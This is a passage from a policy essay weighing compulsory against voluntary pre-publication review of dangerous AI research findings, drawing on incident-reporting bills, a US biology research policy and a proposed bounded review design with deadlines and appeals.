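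Voluntary consultation is seldom enough when an incident embarrasses the company that would report it. The company benefits from staying silent as long as nobody else finds out, and the people who could use the information may not know they need it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that voluntary scrutiny can expose well-intentioned companies to lawsuits and bad publicity while shielding those that refuse to take part. To make scrutiny more attractive, it suggests that contracts could let a company withdraw before an evaluator publishes. More companies might sign up on those terms, but they would be most likely to withdraw when the findings were worst.

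For incidents, a legal duty to report makes more sense. Fist and colleagues would have Congress require incident reports, even though they oppose a mandate for general capability information. They point to the FRONTIER Act, which would require 72-hour reports to state whether an incident was associated with a company's internal use of a model. They also cite the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, which would treat a capability result as a reportable incident if a model shows, without prompting, that it can greatly speed up AI research.

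### The case for compulsion

The best argument for compulsory review is that one defector can make everyone else's restraint useless. If four companies withhold an attack on a cipher and a fifth publishes it, attackers get the method anyway, and the four have given up credit for the discovery for no benefit. Each company can foresee this, so even one that wants to wait has a reason to publish.

Employees of leading AI companies describe this pressure themselves in a July 2026 letter with 1,224 signatures, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They write that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They ask for government support in developing tools to control the pace of AI development, not for review of papers, but the reasoning is the same. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big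 AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* adds that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do.

A law could make all the companies it covers wait equally long, so that none fell behind the others by waiting. It would also cover honest mistakes. If five companies each had a 10% chance of wrongly publishing, a law that reliably stopped four of them would cut the chance of at least one wrongly publishing from 41% to 10%.

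Scher lists compulsory pre-publication review among 28 ways to check compliance with an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. Organisations likely to do forbidden research would submit their results to inspectors, who might use automated classifiers to speed up review. Scher informally estimates that outlawing such research would cut effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and acknowledges that some of the 28 mechanisms may turn out to be undesirable.

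The argument's main weakness is that a national law doesn't cover foreign companies, and small groups that need only a few chips would be hard to find even under an international law. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Compulsion is most useful when every likely holder is a large company in the same country, but in that case a reviewer can also telephone all of them.

### Compulsory review in biology

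The US government already requires review of some dangerous research, though not of papers. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which is work that could seriously harm society by making a virus, bacterium or toxin more dangerous in one of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist vaccines. A new independent body must review any project that might meet this definition before an agency can fund it.

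The body should give its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 in urgent cases. It has to name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report publicly on its recommendations each year. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

No federal official has to read the finished manuscript. The policy suggests that journals consider stricter review for papers on potentially dangerous work, and researchers' safety plans can include warning a publisher before submission. It is sensible to control the experiment instead of the paper after the bird flu dispute, in which the board's advice came too late to keep the results secret.

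But the policy is enforced mostly through federal funding. Institutions that take none are only strongly encouraged to follow it, and are warned that refusing may hurt later funding applications. The policy also generally doesn't cover purely computational research, including software that designs new organisms. AI companies pay for most of their own work, so a rule tied to funding would have little effect on them.

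Microbiologists objected to the policy within days. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) called its definitions broad, its penalties high, and its line between "dangerous" and "potentially dangerous" research ambiguous. The society expects the ban to weaken preparation for future outbreaks. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, reports that projects the National Institutes of Health had paused in June 2025 would stay suspended until agencies finished their guidance and set up the new reviews. Some scientists had so far waited more than a year when the policy came out.

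### The case against compulsion

The microbiologists' complaints apply to AI as well. A vague rule with heavy penalties discourages legal work too, because a careful lawyer will advise against anything the rule might cover. Governments may also use the power for other purposes. The Decoder quotes a former NIST employee who found it "very difficult" to release studies of AI's weaknesses even under President Biden. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that governments often reverse some of their security measures on AI but usually keep others, which leads to more control of information and more concentrated power.

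Precise criteria would reduce this danger. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends defined, objective criteria that experts and AI systems could use to identify dangerous biology research. A similar rule for ciphers could cover only working attacks on systems in use. Writing such a rule for AI capabilities in general would be much harder, since almost any improvement has some harmful use.

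Review can also be slow. Deadlines help, and Scher's classifiers could quickly clear papers that are obviously harmless. The classifiers would help less with the few difficult papers, because one trained on known dangers may miss a new kind of attack.

Companies or agencies could capture the reviewer. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, accepts that safety should not depend on which chief executive is in charge, but thinks a review run by intelligence officials and influenced by large technology companies would be no better. Fist and colleagues also want to avoid rules that penalise cautious laboratories or create a regulator that others can misuse. But voluntary review has the same problem and often leaves fewer records. The risk of capture is therefore a better reason to publish a reviewer's decisions than to leave everything to private conversations.

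The remaining objection is that research would move abroad. Goldwasser doubts that anyone can keep mathematical discoveries within national borders, and OpenAI and Anthropic noted in their joint statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He found that knowledge is far harder to govern than physical things, and that effective controls mostly focus on the latter. He also advised caution about copying how governments handled encryption.

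A large AI company would not leave its data centres and staff behind to avoid a 30-day review, but a small academic group might easily publish through a co-author in another country. Mandatory review would therefore work best on large American companies, and some of them have already shown that they will delay publishing the most dangerous findings without being required to.

These arguments support compulsory incident reports but not a general duty to submit research for review. A dangerous finding is a difficult exception if its holder refuses to delay publication. Even with such a duty, American courts would probably not block the paper unless the harm were immediate.

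### A bounded design

A better approach is to keep entry into review voluntary and place strict limits on the reviewer. Each part of this design has a precedent or has been proposed before.

| Element | Who proposed or used it | Objection or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Certified date of submission | Szilard, for physics journals; *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes registering a restriction and its reason | A date protects scientific credit better than headlines |
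| Short fixed period | The National Science Foundation, 60 days; the US government's biology policy, 90 or 30 days for funding reviews | MIT called the 60-day clause unnecessary; replacing a cipher takes longer |
| Written reasons | The Public Cryptography Study Group; RAND proposes objective criteria for biology | Secrecy limits what a reviewer can explain |
| Independent appeal | The study group, with a panel of five | The government chose all five members |
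| Publication by default | Google Project Zero, for software flaws | The NSA feared that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through |
| Public count | The biology policy's yearly report on recommendations | A count may tell rivals that there is something to find |

Suppose a company deposits a paper on 1 March, and an office certifies the date without revealing that the paper exists. The reviewer has until 31 March. On 20 March it asks the company to remove one step of an attack and wait until July, and explains why in writing. The company appeals to a panel. The reviewer chooses two of the panel's members, a scientific society chooses two more, and those four select a chair. The panel rejects the request to remove the step but finds that a vendor needs another month, so the new limit is 30 April. If nobody has fixed the problem by then, the reviewer's request lapses and the company may publish.

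"Publication by default" means that the reviewer can no longer ask for delay. The company can still choose not to publish, so nobody is forced to release a dangerous method. OpenAI and Anthropic could still keep their attacks secret while banks and phone makers replace the weakened ciphers. The two companies would have to decide this openly and give a reason, instead of relying on a consultation that never formally ends.

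This only partly addresses the NSA's old worry about a blockbuster paper, because an author who wants to publish can do so on the last day, whatever the danger. The panel could allow further extensions, as the US securities rule does for cyber incidents, but each should require new reasons, and there should be a final limit. Otherwise the design would soon resemble the open-ended secrecy it was meant to replace.

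Davida's 1981 objection, that a voluntary scheme can prepare the way for a compulsory one, also applies. The design offers some protection because outsiders could see how the reviewer behaved. If the yearly report showed that the reviewer had delayed 40 of 50 papers and lost most of the appeals, companies would have good grounds to leave.

The count should be a yearly total, across all companies, of texts received, delayed, cut and appealed. This would reveal much less than an immediate notice that a laboratory had delayed a paper on elliptic curves, which would prompt competitors to look for the attack it described. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* points out that governments do not use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars. AI reviewers have better reasons to hide their test questions than to hide how often they delay or cut texts.

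Companies would need something in return for joining. The government could offer the certified date, a quick answer from people who know which systems are at risk, and a written promise not to punish disagreement through contracts or export licences. Companies would find the promise hardest to believe, after what happened to Anthropic in 2026. A company could test it by rejecting the reviewer's advice on a minor paper and seeing whether the government kept its promise.
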